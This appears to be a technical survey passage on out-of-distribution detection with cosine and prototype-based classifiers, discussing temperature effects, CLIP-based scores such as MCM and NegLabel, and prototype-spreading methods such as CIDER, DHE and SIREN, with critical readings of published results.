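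If each image has its own scale s, the network can give a less confident prediction on a difficult example by lowering s, without changing the cosines. It is unclear whether this explains the good detection results, and Techapanurak and colleagues leave the reason open.

The ablation supports learning the scale mainly as a convenience. With the same weight decay, the best fixed scale did better than the learned one on both datasets. The learned scale did better only when weight decay was removed from the final layer, and the paper doesn't report fixed scales with that change. The cosine networks also classified less accurately than ordinary ones, with 95.72% against 95.99% on CIFAR-10 and 78.53% against 81.04% on CIFAR-100.

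### The von Mises–Fisher distribution

Softmax over cosines also has a probabilistic interpretation, in which the temperature describes how widely each class spreads over the hypersphere. The von Mises–Fisher distribution is the counterpart, for directions, of a round Gaussian. Its density at a unit vector z is

p(z) = C(κ) e^(κ μ·z),

where μ is the mean direction and κ is the concentration. At κ = 0 all directions are equally likely, and as κ grows the distribution gathers around μ. The factor C(κ) makes the total probability equal to one. It depends on κ and on the number of dimensions, but not on μ.

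Suppose each class k follows such a distribution around its prototype μₖ, and all classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k given the feature z is

P(k | z) = C(κₖ) e^(κₖ μₖ·z) / Σⱼ C(κⱼ) e^(κⱼ μⱼ·z).

If every class has the same concentration κ, the factors C(κ) cancel, leaving the softmax of the cosines with temperature τ = 1/κ.

When classes have different concentrations, the nearest prototype may not belong to the most probable class. For example, two classes in three dimensions might have concentrations of 10 and 2, and a feature might have a cosine of 0.6 with both prototypes. Softmax over the cosines gives each class a probability of 0.5, but Bayes' rule gives the more spread-out class 0.83, because a member of the compact class would rarely lie so far from its prototype.

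Although the softmax matches a von Mises–Fisher model with κ = 1/τ, the temperature is better understood as a training setting than as an estimate of how compact the classes are. CIDER trains with τ = 0.1, which corresponds to κ = 10. In 512 dimensions, a von Mises–Fisher distribution with κ = 10 is almost uniform, with an average cosine of about 0.02 between a sample and the mean direction. An average cosine of 0.9 would need a κ of about 2,400.

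Another problem with using the class probability for detection is that it gives the chance that an input belongs to class k assuming it belongs to one of the known classes. Suppose one feature has cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 with two prototypes, and another has 0.3 and 0.1. Softmax gives both features the same probabilities at every temperature, because the gap is 0.2 in both cases. Under the von Mises–Fisher model with τ = 0.1, however, the density of familiar features is e⁶, or about 400, times higher at the first feature than at the second. Up to a constant, the log of this density equals log Σ e^(cos/τ), an energy score computed from cosines. If the model were accurate, this score would be a more suitable measure of familiarity than the class probability.

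### Temperature in the detection score

Changing the temperature at test time has no effect on a detector that uses the largest cosine, because dividing every cosine by the same positive number leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. Softmax scores depend on the other cosines too, so their order can change. Take two inputs and three classes:

| Input | Cosines | Softmax score, τ = 1 | Softmax score, τ = 0.01 |
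|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28, 0.26, 0.10 | 0.355 | 0.881 |
| B | 0.26, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.342 | 0.965 |

Input A ranks higher at τ = 1 and input B at τ = 0.01. The order changes at a temperature of about 0.029.

At high temperatures, all the exponentials are close to straight lines, and the softmax score of the top class is approximately

1/K + (s₁ − s̄) / (Kτ),

where K is the number of classes, s₁ the largest cosine and s̄ the average of all the cosines. The ranking then depends on the gap between the largest cosine and the average, which is 0.067 for A and 0.027 for B. Raising the temperature further brings all the scores closer to 1/K but hardly changes their order.

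At low temperatures, almost all the probability outside the top class goes to the runner-up. The ranking then depends on the gap between the two largest cosines, which is 0.02 for A and 0.04 for B. At very low temperatures, rounding also makes some scores equal, for example those of inputs with gaps of 0.04 or more at τ = 0.002.

With only two classes the distinction disappears. The softmax score then depends on a single gap, and no temperature can change the ranking.

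The energy score, T·log Σ e^(fᵢ/T), also has a temperature. It approaches the largest logit when T is low and, apart from a constant, the average logit when T is high. LogitNorm networks have small logits, so Wei and colleagues set T to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100. With these settings, LogitNorm lowered the energy score's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 26.82% to 19.14%. A different temperature may partly explain why LogitNorm made the energy score perform worse in tests by Regmi and colleagues.

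### Why ODIN uses a temperature of 1,000

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, one of the earliest detection methods, which uses ordinary logits. ODIN divides the logits of a trained network by a temperature T of up to 1,000, far higher than would seem reasonable in training, and uses the highest softmax probability as the score. It also changes every pixel of the image slightly in the direction that raises this score. The score tends to rise more for familiar images, which widens the gap between their scores and those of unfamiliar images.

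Liang and colleagues explain the high temperature by expanding the softmax score for large T:

S ≈ 1 / [N − (1/T) Σ (f_c − fᵢ) + (1/2T²) Σ (f_c − fᵢ)²],

where N is the number of classes and f_c the largest logit. The first sum measures how far the largest logit exceeds the others. It was usually larger for familiar images, and it raises their scores. The second sum lowers the score, and it grows when the other logits are spread out. Among images with the same first sum, familiar ones tended to have the larger second sum. In a photograph of a dog, for instance, the logit for cats may be almost as high as the one for dogs while the logit for trucks is far lower. Raising T reduces the influence of the second sum, and what is left is the gap between the largest logit and the average. In their experiments detection changed little once T exceeded about 100.

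This is the same high-temperature limit as for cosines. Dividing the cosines of inputs A and B by 0.01 gives logits of (28, 26, 10) and (26, 22, 22). Softmax ranks B higher at T = 1, as it did for the cosines at τ = 0.01, and A higher at T = 100, as it did at τ = 1. The effect of a temperature depends on its size relative to the differences between scores. Logits often differ by ten or more, and cosines by a tenth or less, so temperatures of 1,000 for logits and 1 for cosines have much the same effect.

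With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped Tiny ImageNet images, which had black frames in the shared copies. When Liang and colleagues tested more closely related data, training a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and using the other 20 as unfamiliar data, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. They tuned T and the size of the pixel change on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset. Wei and colleagues instead fixed T at 1,000, and on CIFAR-10 average FPR95 improved from 49.52% to 40.32% but AUROC fell from 91.55% to 87.21%.

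### Class names as prototypes

Temperature matters especially in vision-language models such as CLIP, because their cosines lie close together. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, trained on 400 million captioned images to give each image a higher cosine with its own caption than with other captions. A user can build a classifier without training images of the classes by encoding a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog" for each class and using the text vectors as prototypes. "Unfamiliar" then means outside the user's list of class names, even if CLIP's training images included many such objects.

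Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, used these prototypes for a detection score called Maximum Concept Matching, or MCM. It is the highest softmax probability computed from the cosines sᵢ between the image and the K class names:

S(x) = maxᵢ e^(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ), usually with τ = 1.

They compared MCM with the largest cosine alone, using photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), two sets of scenes and a set of textures as unfamiliar data. Average FPR95, in per cent, was:

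| Familiar data | Largest cosine | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 69.08 | 42.74 |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 13.93 | 2.60 |
| 10 ImageNet classes | 2.22 | 0.33 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 2.37 | 1.86 |
| Stanford-Cars | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Oxford-Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 0.14 | 1.70 |

In another test, with 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and iNaturalist as unfamiliar data, softmax at τ = 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points. Raising τ to 10 made little further difference, as expected near the high-temperature limit.

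At τ = 1, MCM ranks images almost exactly by their largest cosine minus their average cosine. Subtracting the average probably explains both the large gain on ImageNet and the loss on pets. Some images have higher cosines than others with almost any text, and with 1,000 varied class names, the average mostly measures this irrelevant tendency. But when every class name is a breed of cat or dog, a high average is evidence that the image shows a pet, and subtracting it discards that evidence.

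MCM needs no training, but it was not the best detector for CLIP features. When Ming, Cai and colleagues trained a linear ImageNet classifier on features from the larger CLIP-L model, its energy score reached an average FPR95 of 29.42%, compared with 38.17% for MCM. The same classifier's softmax score did much worse, at 53.71%. Ordinary training had made one logit much larger than the rest, so softmax at a temperature of 1 was probably far from the high-temperature limit.

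### What the MCM theorem proves

Ming, Cai and colleagues also give a condition under which softmax cannot increase the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts. They assume that an unfamiliar image has similar cosines with all class names except possibly the top one. More precisely, if s₂ is the second-highest cosine, the average difference between s₂ and the cosines of all classes but the top one is always less than a constant δ. Let λ be the detection threshold for MCM and λ₀ the threshold for the largest cosine. The theorem states that MCM accepts no more unfamiliar images than the largest cosine does whenever τ is greater than

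T = λ(K−1)(λ₀ + δ − s₂) / (Kλ − 1).

Raising the temperature cannot guarantee that the condition holds, because λ depends on τ. If the detector must keep accepting 95% of familiar images, raising τ brings λ closer to 1/K, which makes the formula's denominator smaller and T larger. At high temperatures T grows roughly in proportion to τ, so whether the condition holds depends on the cosines.

To check the condition with 100 ImageNet classes, they read approximate values from their score distributions: λ₀ = 0.26, δ = 0.03, s₂ = 0.23 and, at τ = 1, λ = 0.011. These give T = 0.65, which is below 1 as required. But T is very sensitive to rounding. Any λ from 0.0105 to 0.0115 rounds to 0.011, and T falls from 1.25 to 0.46 across that range. The measured drop in FPR95 is much better evidence for softmax than this check.

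### After fine-tuning, the largest cosine does well

The advantage of MCM shrinks when users adapt CLIP to their own classes. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, tested several ways of doing this with 16 images per class. One of them, CoOp, keeps both encoders fixed and replaces the words "a photo of a" with four learned vectors. CoCoOp also adjusts these vectors to each image. With Caltech-101, a varied set of object photographs, as the familiar data, average FPR95 was as follows, in per cent:

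| Adaptation | Largest cosine | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.96 | 15.28 |
| CoOp | 8.35 | 6.41 |
| CoCoOp | 5.94 | 5.02 |

CoOp and CoCoOp moved the text prototypes closer to familiar images and farther from unfamiliar ones. The angles changed by only a few degrees, but that made the largest cosine a good score by itself. After adaptation, the largest cosine did slightly better than MCM on the food, pet and car datasets. On ImageNet-1K, MCM's FPR95 was still 7.44 points lower, compared with 26 points lower without adaptation.

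CLIP's classification temperature is a poor choice for MCM. CLIP multiplies its cosines by about 100 before softmax, which corresponds to τ = 0.01. Ming and Li compared this setting with a temperature chosen for the dataset, after adapting three versions of CLIP to Caltech-101 with CoOp. The dataset-specific temperature lowered FPR95 from 36.67% to 14.67% with a ResNet-50 image encoder, from 27.11% to 8.54% with a ResNet-101, and from 26.40% to 6.17% with a vision transformer.

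This is probably because the low temperature ranks images by the gap between their two highest cosines. A photograph of a husky also has a high cosine with the name of another sled-dog breed, so this gap can be small even though the image is familiar. One similar class has little effect on the average of a hundred or a thousand cosines.

### NegLabel: when a low temperature works better

The best temperature also depends on what the detector adds up. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, gave CLIP 10,000 additional labels for things that are not among the known classes. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from the dictionary database WordNet and keeps those least similar to the known class names. Its score is the share of the total softmax probability that goes to the known classes:

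S(x) = Σ e^(sᵢ/τ) over known labels / Σ e^(sⱼ/τ) over all labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 known labels and an image has a cosine of 0.30 with one label and 0.15 with every other. At τ = 0.01, the score is 0.997 if the matching label is a known class and 0.0003 if it is a negative label. At τ = 1, the two scores are 0.09092 and 0.09091. In the high-temperature limit, the score depends on the average cosine with the known labels minus the average with the negative ones, and one good match among 1,000 labels barely changes an average. MCM avoids this because it compares the largest cosine with the average.

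Jiang and colleagues tested many temperatures with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data. These are some of the results, averaged over four unfamiliar datasets, in per cent:

| τ | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93.10 | 26.86 |
| 0.01 | 94.21 | 25.40 |
| 0.025 | 84.83 | 58.93 |
| 0.032 | 93.09 | 27.05 |
| 0.32 | 94.22 | 25.50 |
| 1 | 87.78 | 52.85 |
| 10 | 81.32 | 65.12 |

The paper describes a single peak at τ = 0.01, but the results have a second one at 0.32. The score changes smoothly with the temperature, so a jump of eight points between 0.025 and 0.032 is hard to explain. The results from 0.032 upwards also rise and fall much like those from 0.001 upwards, which suggests that some of the temperatures are mislabelled. The poor result at τ = 10 is more credible because it agrees with a separate test, in which weighted sums of cosines replaced the exponentials and the AUROC was 81.27%.

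At τ = 0.01, NegLabel did much better than MCM, which had an FPR95 of 43.93% in the same comparison. The energy score computed from the known class names alone did worse than both, with an FPR95 of 82.21%, so the von Mises–Fisher argument for energy does not apply to text prototypes without further adjustment.

Adding up the probabilities of all the known labels also makes NegLabel less sensitive to confusion between them. When an image could be either of two known breeds, MCM's score falls because the probability is split between them, but NegLabel counts both shares. This probably helped when Jiang and colleagues replaced the familiar photographs with black-and-white sketches of the same classes. MCM's FPR95 rose to 70.13%, while NegLabel's rose only to 27.42%.

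### Medical images and lists of two classes

MCM has been less reliable on specialised medical models. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, compared it with the largest cosine on three kinds of unfamiliar data: other diagnoses, the same diagnoses in a different kind of image, and ordinary ImageNet photographs. AUROC, in per cent, was:

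| Model | Score | Other diagnoses | Different kind of image | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP | Largest cosine | 44.0 | 62.5 | 47.2 |
| UniMedCLIP | MCM | 53.7 | 75.9 | 62.9 |
| QuiltNet | Largest cosine | 60.9 | 38.1 | 83.2 |
| QuiltNet | MCM | 55.9 | 39.8 | 51.9 |

QuiltNet, a model for microscope images of tissue, was tested with only two known classes, benign tissue and adenocarcinoma, a type of cancer. With two classes, MCM measures only how much closer the image is to one name than to the other. A holiday photograph may have a low cosine with both names and still be clearly closer to one of them. The largest cosine is low when neither name fits, which probably explains its 31-point lead over MCM on ImageNet photographs. Tuning the temperature could not have closed this gap, because with two classes MCM ranks the images in the same order at every temperature.

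## How are prototypes trained so that unfamiliar inputs fall between them?

The largest cosine is a good detection score only if unfamiliar features have low cosines with every prototype. Because training does not include the unfamiliar inputs, it can promote this only indirectly, for example by spreading the prototypes apart. If an unfamiliar feature lies between two classes, a wider angle between their prototypes leaves it farther from both.

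A feature exactly halfway between two prototypes that are θ apart has a cosine of cos(θ/2) with each, which is 0.866 for θ = 60°, 0.707 for 90° and 0.5 for 120°. A detector with a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepts the midpoint at 60° and flags it at 90°. Features equally close to more than two prototypes are easier to detect. If m prototypes are at right angles to one another, the direction in the middle has a cosine of 1/√m with each, or 0.577 for three and 0.447 for five.

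Ming and colleagues designed CIDER so that unfamiliar inputs fall between the clusters of known classes. In their example, cats and dogs are known classes and foxes are not. A fox resembles both, so its feature should land between the two clusters, and the detector is more likely to flag it if the clusters are far apart.

### Why unfamiliar features are not random directions

Spreading the prototypes would be pointless if unfamiliar features pointed in random directions. In 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.04 with any given prototype, and its highest cosine with any of ten prototypes would be about 0.07. Familiar features often have cosines above 0.9 with their nearest prototype, so a cosine detector would make almost no errors.

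Abrahao measured where the features actually lie in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Features | Highest cosine with a class mean | Share of length inside the familiar subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar training images | 0.958 | 0.981 |
| Near-OOD | 0.719 | 0.953 |
| Far-OOD | 0.699 | 0.949 |
| Familiar features with shuffled coordinates | 0.096 | 0.171 |

The familiar subspace consists of the few directions in which familiar features mainly vary. Ten class means, measured from their overall mean, span nine dimensions, and a random direction in 512 dimensions would have about 13% of its length there. The shuffled features come close to that. Real unfamiliar images have about 95% of their length inside the familiar subspace, almost as much as familiar ones. Their highest cosine is also near 0.667, the cosine that a midpoint between two classes has with each of them when ten classes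 are equally spaced.

This is probably because a network can only represent a new image using the patterns it has learned. An image of a fox activates the coordinates for fur and pointed ears, which the network learned from cats and dogs, but no coordinate represents foxes. Dietterich and a co-author (2022) propose a related idea, the Familiarity Hypothesis, which holds that detectors based on logits succeed because they detect the absence of familiar features rather than novelty itself.

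*NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and found that the mean of all unfamiliar features became nearly perpendicular to every class mean. Individual unfamiliar features can still lie between classes, even though this finding seems to suggest otherwise. Suppose three class directions lie 120° apart in a plane, and three unfamiliar features lie midway between them, each tilted slightly out of the plane in the same direction. Their components within the plane cancel out, so their mean is perpendicular to all three classes, yet each feature has a cosine of almost 0.5 with two of them.

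### Supervised contrastive training

CIDER builds on two earlier methods, SSD+ and KNN+, which share the same training and differ in the detection score. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, describe the training. The program makes two randomly altered copies of each image in a batch, passes them through the encoder and a small extra network called a projection head, and scales each output to a vector u of length one. The supervised contrastive loss then draws images of the same class together and pushes other images away. For one copy i it is

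L = −log [ average of e^(uᵢ·uₖ/τ) over the same class / sum of e^(uᵢ·uₖ/τ) over all other copies ].

Suppose the batch contains two other copies from the same class, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8, and two from different classes, with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. At τ = 0.1 the loss is 0.695. With two same-class copies it cannot fall below log 2, or 0.693, so pushing the other classes farther away could lower it by only 0.002. Further training therefore does little to separate the classes, although the nearest copy from another class is only 73° away. That angle is enough for classification, but it leaves less room between the classes for unfamiliar features than a wider one would.

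After training, SSD+ discards the projection head and normalises the encoder's features. It groups the training features into clusters without using the labels and scores a test image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. This distance gives less weight to the directions in which the training features vary most. Sehwag and colleagues chose it because, for CIFAR-10 features, those directions were the least useful for recognising CIFAR-100 images.

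KNN+ replaces the Mahalanobis distance with the kNN score. Sun and colleagues compared both scores with and without contrastive training, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Average FPR95, in per cent, was:

| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 37.94 | 87.43 |
| Cross-entropy | kNN | 29.15 | 54.68 |
| Contrastive | Mahalanobis (SSD+) | 16.52 | 63.24 |
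| Contrastive | kNN (KNN+) | 11.07 | 38.47 |

Contrastive training improved detection with both scores on both datasets. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since the contrastive CIFAR-10 network trained for 500 epochs and the cross-entropy one for 100. KNN+ had an FPR95 of 38.83% on a harder test that used CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar data for CIFAR-10, more than three times its average on the five standard sets.

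### How CIDER works

CIDER keeps the projection head and the normalisation but compares images with class prototypes instead of with each other. Each training step has seven parts:

1. Make two randomly altered copies of each image in a batch of 512.
2. Pass each copy through the encoder and a two-layer projection head, which outputs 128 numbers.
3. Scale this output to length one. The result is the embedding z.
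4. Move the prototype μ of the image's class slightly towards z.
5. Compute the compactness loss, which is high when embeddings are far from their own prototypes.
6. Compute the dispersion loss, which is high when prototypes are close together.
7. Adjust the encoder and the head to lower the sum of the dispersion loss and twice the compactness loss.

The compactness loss for an image of class y is

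L_comp = −log [ e^(z·μ_y/τ) / Σⱼ e^(z·μⱼ/τ) ], summed over all classes j.

Ming and colleagues derive this loss, which is cross-entropy on cosines with τ = 0.1, from the von Mises–Fisher model. Like the contrastive loss, it soon stops separating the classes. With two classes and an embedding exactly on its own prototype, the loss is only 0.0067 when the prototypes are 60° apart.

The dispersion loss does not level off in this way. For C classes it is

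L_dis = (1/C) Σᵢ log [ (1/(C−1)) Σ e^(μᵢ·μⱼ/τ) ], with the inner sum over the classes j other than i.

With two classes, this loss is the cosine between the prototypes divided by τ. It falls from 5 at 60° to 0 at 90° and −10 at 180°, so moving the prototypes farther apart always lowers it. With more classes, the exponentials give most weight to the closest pairs. For example, a class whose cosines with two others are 0.5 and −0.5 has a term of 4.3 in the loss, compared with 0 if both cosines are 0, even though the average cosine is the same. The loss therefore acts mainly on pairs such as cat and dog, which would otherwise end up close together.

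Step 4 uses a moving average:

μ ← αμ + (1 − α)z, rescaled to length one.

If the prototype is (1,0) and the new embedding is (0,1), the prototype turns by 3° with α = 0.95 and by 45° with α = 0.5. Updating a moving average avoids recomputing the mean of every class over the whole training set. The dispersion loss contains only prototypes, which gradient descent does not adjust directly, so the loss can affect the encoder only through the embeddings just added to the average.

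Ming and colleagues also tried learning the prototypes by gradient descent, as many earlier methods do. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 over three runs was 12.57% with the moving average and about five points higher with learned prototypes. The learned prototypes were also more sensitive to their starting positions.

At test time, CIDER uses the kNN score on the embeddings by default, with k = 300 for CIFAR-100, so it does not need the prototypes.

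### What CIDER achieved in 2022

Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and compared CIDER with their own run of KNN+. The results, in per cent, were:

| OOD set | FPR95, KNN+ | FPR95, CIDER | AUROC, KNN+ | AUROC, CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.23 | 23.09 | 92.78 | 95.16 |
| Places365 | 80.74 | 79.63 | 77.58 | 73.43 |
| LSUN | 48.99 | 16.16 | 89.30 | 96.33 |
| iSUN | 74.99 | 71.68 | 82.69 | 82.98 |
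| Textures | 57.15 | 43.87 | 88.35 | 90.42 |
| Average | 60.22 | 46.89 | 86.14 | 87.67 |

The 13-point drop in average FPR95 is much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about two points. But AUROC rose by only 1.5 points, and LSUN accounts for half of the drop in FPR95. Without LSUN, average FPR95 fell from 63.0% to 54.6%. The LSUN set is probably the cropped copy with the black frames, because Ming and colleagues list the same CIFAR-10 results for older detectors on LSUN as Sun and colleagues list for the cropped copy. The figures may also be slightly optimistic, since they use α = 0.5, which worked best on these same five OOD sets.

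CIDER's training mattered more than the choice of OOD score. When scored with the Mahalanobis distance instead of kNN, CIDER had an average FPR95 of 44.39%, compared with 67.16% for SSD+. None of the five test sets is near-OOD. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, Abrahao found that CIDER had an AUROC of 79.19%, similar to ordinary training.

### Where the features went

To check the geometric explanation, Ming and colleagues measured angles in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how much farther unfamiliar images were from their nearest prototype than familiar images were, averaged over five OOD sets.

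| Training | Between prototypes | Familiar image to its prototype | ID–OOD separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

The classes became only slightly more compact from one method to the next, while the prototypes moved much farther apart and the separation grew, which fits the explanation. The projection head may contribute to the wider angles, because the 90° limit on ReLU features does not apply to a head that ends in a linear layer.

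But the numbers do not fit the picture of a feature halfway between two classes. Adding the last two columns gives the approximate angle between an unfamiliar image and its nearest prototype:

| Training | Midpoint of two prototypes | Average unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 34° | 37° |
| Supervised contrastive | 38° | 52° |
| CIDER | 44° | 64° |

In the ordinary network, unfamiliar images are about as far from the nearest prototype as the midpoint between two prototypes would be. With CIDER they are 20° farther away than the midpoint. One would expect an angle of 64° for a feature equally close to five prototypes at right angles to each other, or for one partly outside the directions the prototypes span. Widening the gap between pairs of classes therefore explains only part of the separation. From contrastive training to CIDER, the midpoint moved by 6° and the average unfamiliar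 image by about 12°.

The extra separation also had little effect on detection. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 13.66% for KNN+ and 12.95% for CIDER, a difference smaller than CIDER's standard deviation of 1.31 points between runs. Sun and colleagues had reported 11.07% for KNN+ with larger batches. The effect may be small because separation is calculated from averages, whereas FPR95 depends on the unfamiliar images closest to a prototype and the familiar images farthest from one. For example, moving an image of a house number from 60° to 75° away from the nearest prototype increases the average separation, but a detector would flag the image at either angle.

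### Testing the dispersion loss

A more direct test is to remove one of the two losses. Ming and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100, with the following AUROC values, in per cent:

| OOD set | Compactness only | Dispersion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.33 | 46.48 | 95.16 |
| Places365 | 79.63 | 54.76 | 73.43 |
| LSUN | 85.75 | 69.81 | 96.33 |
| iSUN | 84.45 | 54.99 | 82.98 |
| Textures | 87.21 | 44.26 | 90.42 |
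| Average | 85.67 | 54.06 | 87.67 |

The dispersion loss is useless by itself, with an average AUROC close to guessing and a classification accuracy of 2%. It has no term tying images to their class prototypes, so nothing makes images of the same class cluster together.

Adding the dispersion loss to the compactness loss raised the average by two points. This table only weakly supports Ming and colleagues' conclusion that dispersion is the key to detection, because the whole gain comes from LSUN. On the other four sets, the average was 85.66% without the dispersion loss and 85.50% with it, as losses on Places365 and iSUN slightly outweighed gains on SVHN and Textures.

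The six-point drop on Places365 is uncertain. The value of 79.63 for compactness alone is also CIDER's FPR95 there, so one of the two could be a copying error. CIDER's AUROC on Places365 also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Still, a real drop is plausible, because SSD+ and KNN+ reached 79.90% and 77.58% on that set without a dispersion loss.

Places365 and iSUN consist of scene photographs, and CIFAR-100 has classes such as forest, sea and road. Many of the scene photographs may therefore lie close to one prototype rather than between several. Spreading the prototypes does not help detect such images, since a feature 15° from the "forest" prototype stays 15° away however far the other prototypes move.

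The number of classes may also help explain the small gain. With 100 classes, the compactness loss already accounts for much of the spread between prototypes, because the terms for the 99 wrong classes add up. If all prototypes were 60° apart, an embedding exactly on its own prototype would still have a loss of 0.51, compared with 0.0067 for two classes. At 90°, the loss with 100 classes would be 0.0045. The dispersion loss then matters mostly for the few pairs of classes that remain close together.

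### Prototypes fixed before training

CIDER also does not reach the widest possible spacing. Ten prototypes can be at most 96.4° apart on average, but CIDER's were 87.5° apart. In *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue that training can get stuck in a poor arrangement. Their method, DHE, spaces the prototypes before training and then keeps them fixed.

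As in neural collapse, the ideal cosine for every pair of K prototypes is −1/(K−1). To reach it, DHE starts from the average embedding of each class and minimises

L = (1/K) Σᵢ log [ (1/(K−1)) Σ e^((μᵢ·μⱼ + 1/(K−1))²/t) ], with the inner sum over the classes j other than i.

The loss is zero when every pair has the ideal cosine and positive otherwise. The network then trains with a single loss of the same form as CIDER's compactness loss, but with fixed prototypes.

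With four or more classes, the sum of squared distances between prototypes can reach its maximum without all pairs having the same cosine, contrary to what Zou and colleagues state. For example, two prototypes at the north pole of a sphere and two at the south pole give the same total as four equally spaced ones, even though the prototypes in each pair coincide. DHE avoids this arrangement because its loss penalises each pair's deviation from the ideal cosine. Equally spaced prototypes can also be computed without optimisation, by subtracting the mean of the K coordinate unit vectors from each of them and rescaling. For three classes, this gives (2,−1,−1), (−1,2,−1) and (−1,−1,2), each divided by √6, and every pair has a cosine of −1/2.

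Spacing K prototypes equally takes at least K − 1 dimensions, so the 128-dimensional embeddings are large enough for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 but not for the 1,000 of ImageNet. In high dimensions, random prototypes already have most of this spacing. A hundred random directions in 128 dimensions are on average 90° apart, only slightly less than the maximum of 90.6°, though the closest pair is likely to be around 70° apart. For CIFAR-100, the main benefit of equal spacing over random prototypes would therefore be to separate the closest pairs.

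With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 and the kNN score, Zou and colleagues obtained these averages over the same five kinds of OOD data:

| Training | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive (KNN+) | 62.21 | 86.39 | 50 |
| CIDER | 48.89 | 87.39 | 131 |
| DHE | 43.52 | 87.82 | 50 |

DHE's FPR95 is more than five points lower than CIDER's in this comparison, and about three points lower than the 46.89% in the original CIDER paper. The gain in AUROC is only 0.4 points. The saving in training time is clearer, and Zou and colleagues attribute it to CIDER's constant prototype updates, which DHE does not need.

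A possible drawback of fixed spacing is that it places cat as far from dog as from truck, although images of cats and dogs have more in common. A class whose images fall into several distinct groups may also be hard to gather around one fixed point.

### Does wider spacing guarantee fewer errors?

Zou and colleagues support DHE with a theorem. For a detector based on distance, they state, the share of unfamiliar inputs that it wrongly accepts is proportional to

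(average distance from an embedding to its class prototype) / (average distance between prototypes).

The number of errors can be proportional to this ratio only under an added assumption about the unfamiliar data, for example that it moves away from the prototypes as these spread. Without such an assumption, making classes more compact and spreading the prototypes would not always reduce errors, because the ratio depends only on familiar data and the number of errors must also depend on where the unfamiliar inputs land. If they land exactly on the prototypes, the detector accepts all of them, whatever the spacing, whereas it flags all of them if they are at right angles to every prototype and the classes are compact.

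The threshold in the argument is also unrealistically low. It lies σ/√α below the average familiar score, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and α is the share of familiar inputs that the detector may reject. For α = 5%, this is 4.5 standard deviations. Zou and colleagues treat it as the highest threshold allowed, but if the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 1.64 standard deviations below the average rejects only 5% of familiar inputs. A detector with their lower threshold would accept many more unfamiliar inputs.

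The angles that Ming and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 allow a rough check. Converting them to distances gives the ratio for each type of training, shown here with the average FPR95 of a distance-based score on the same five OOD sets:

| Training | Ratio | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.384 | 29.15 |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.313 | 13.66 |
| CIDER | 0.268 | 12.95 |

Moving from cross-entropy to contrastive training lowers the ratio by 19% and FPR95 by 53%. Moving from contrastive training to CIDER lowers the ratio by 14% but FPR95 by only 5%. The three networks rank in the predicted order, but FPR95 is not proportional to the ratio, and a matching order among only three networks is weak evidence. The theorem is better read as a reason to try wide spacing than as a guarantee that it works.

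### Object detection

Prototypes can also help object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. A detector may label an unfamiliar object as one of the known classes. *SIREN* (Du, Gozum and colleagues, 2022) adds a projection head and moving-average prototypes to these networks, with an extra loss that draws each object's embedding towards its class prototype. This loss resembles CIDER's compactness loss, except that each class has its own learned concentration κ, so some classes can be more spread out than others. SIREN has no dispersion loss.

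The SIREN experiments used a transformer-based detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, a set of photographs with 20 labelled kinds of object, and took unfamiliar objects from another collection, MS-COCO. With the kNN score, SIREN raised AUROC from 62.15% to 78.23% and lowered FPR95 from 91.80% to 64.77%. Accuracy on the known objects stayed about the same. With Faster R-CNN, an older type of detector, AUROC rose less, from 87.14% to 89.67%.

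Learning a separate concentration κ for each class contributed little, since AUROC was still 77.67% with κ fixed at 10 for all classes. Most of the improvement therefore came from forming compact clusters around the prototypes, even without a term that spreads the prototypes apart.

SIREN did not need equally spaced prototypes either. Du and colleagues tried embeddings with 8 to 80 dimensions, and 16 worked best, with an AUROC of 78.23% compared with 76.86% for 64. SIREN's 20 prototypes could not have been equally spaced in 16 dimensions, because that requires at least 19.

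## Is one prototype per class enough?

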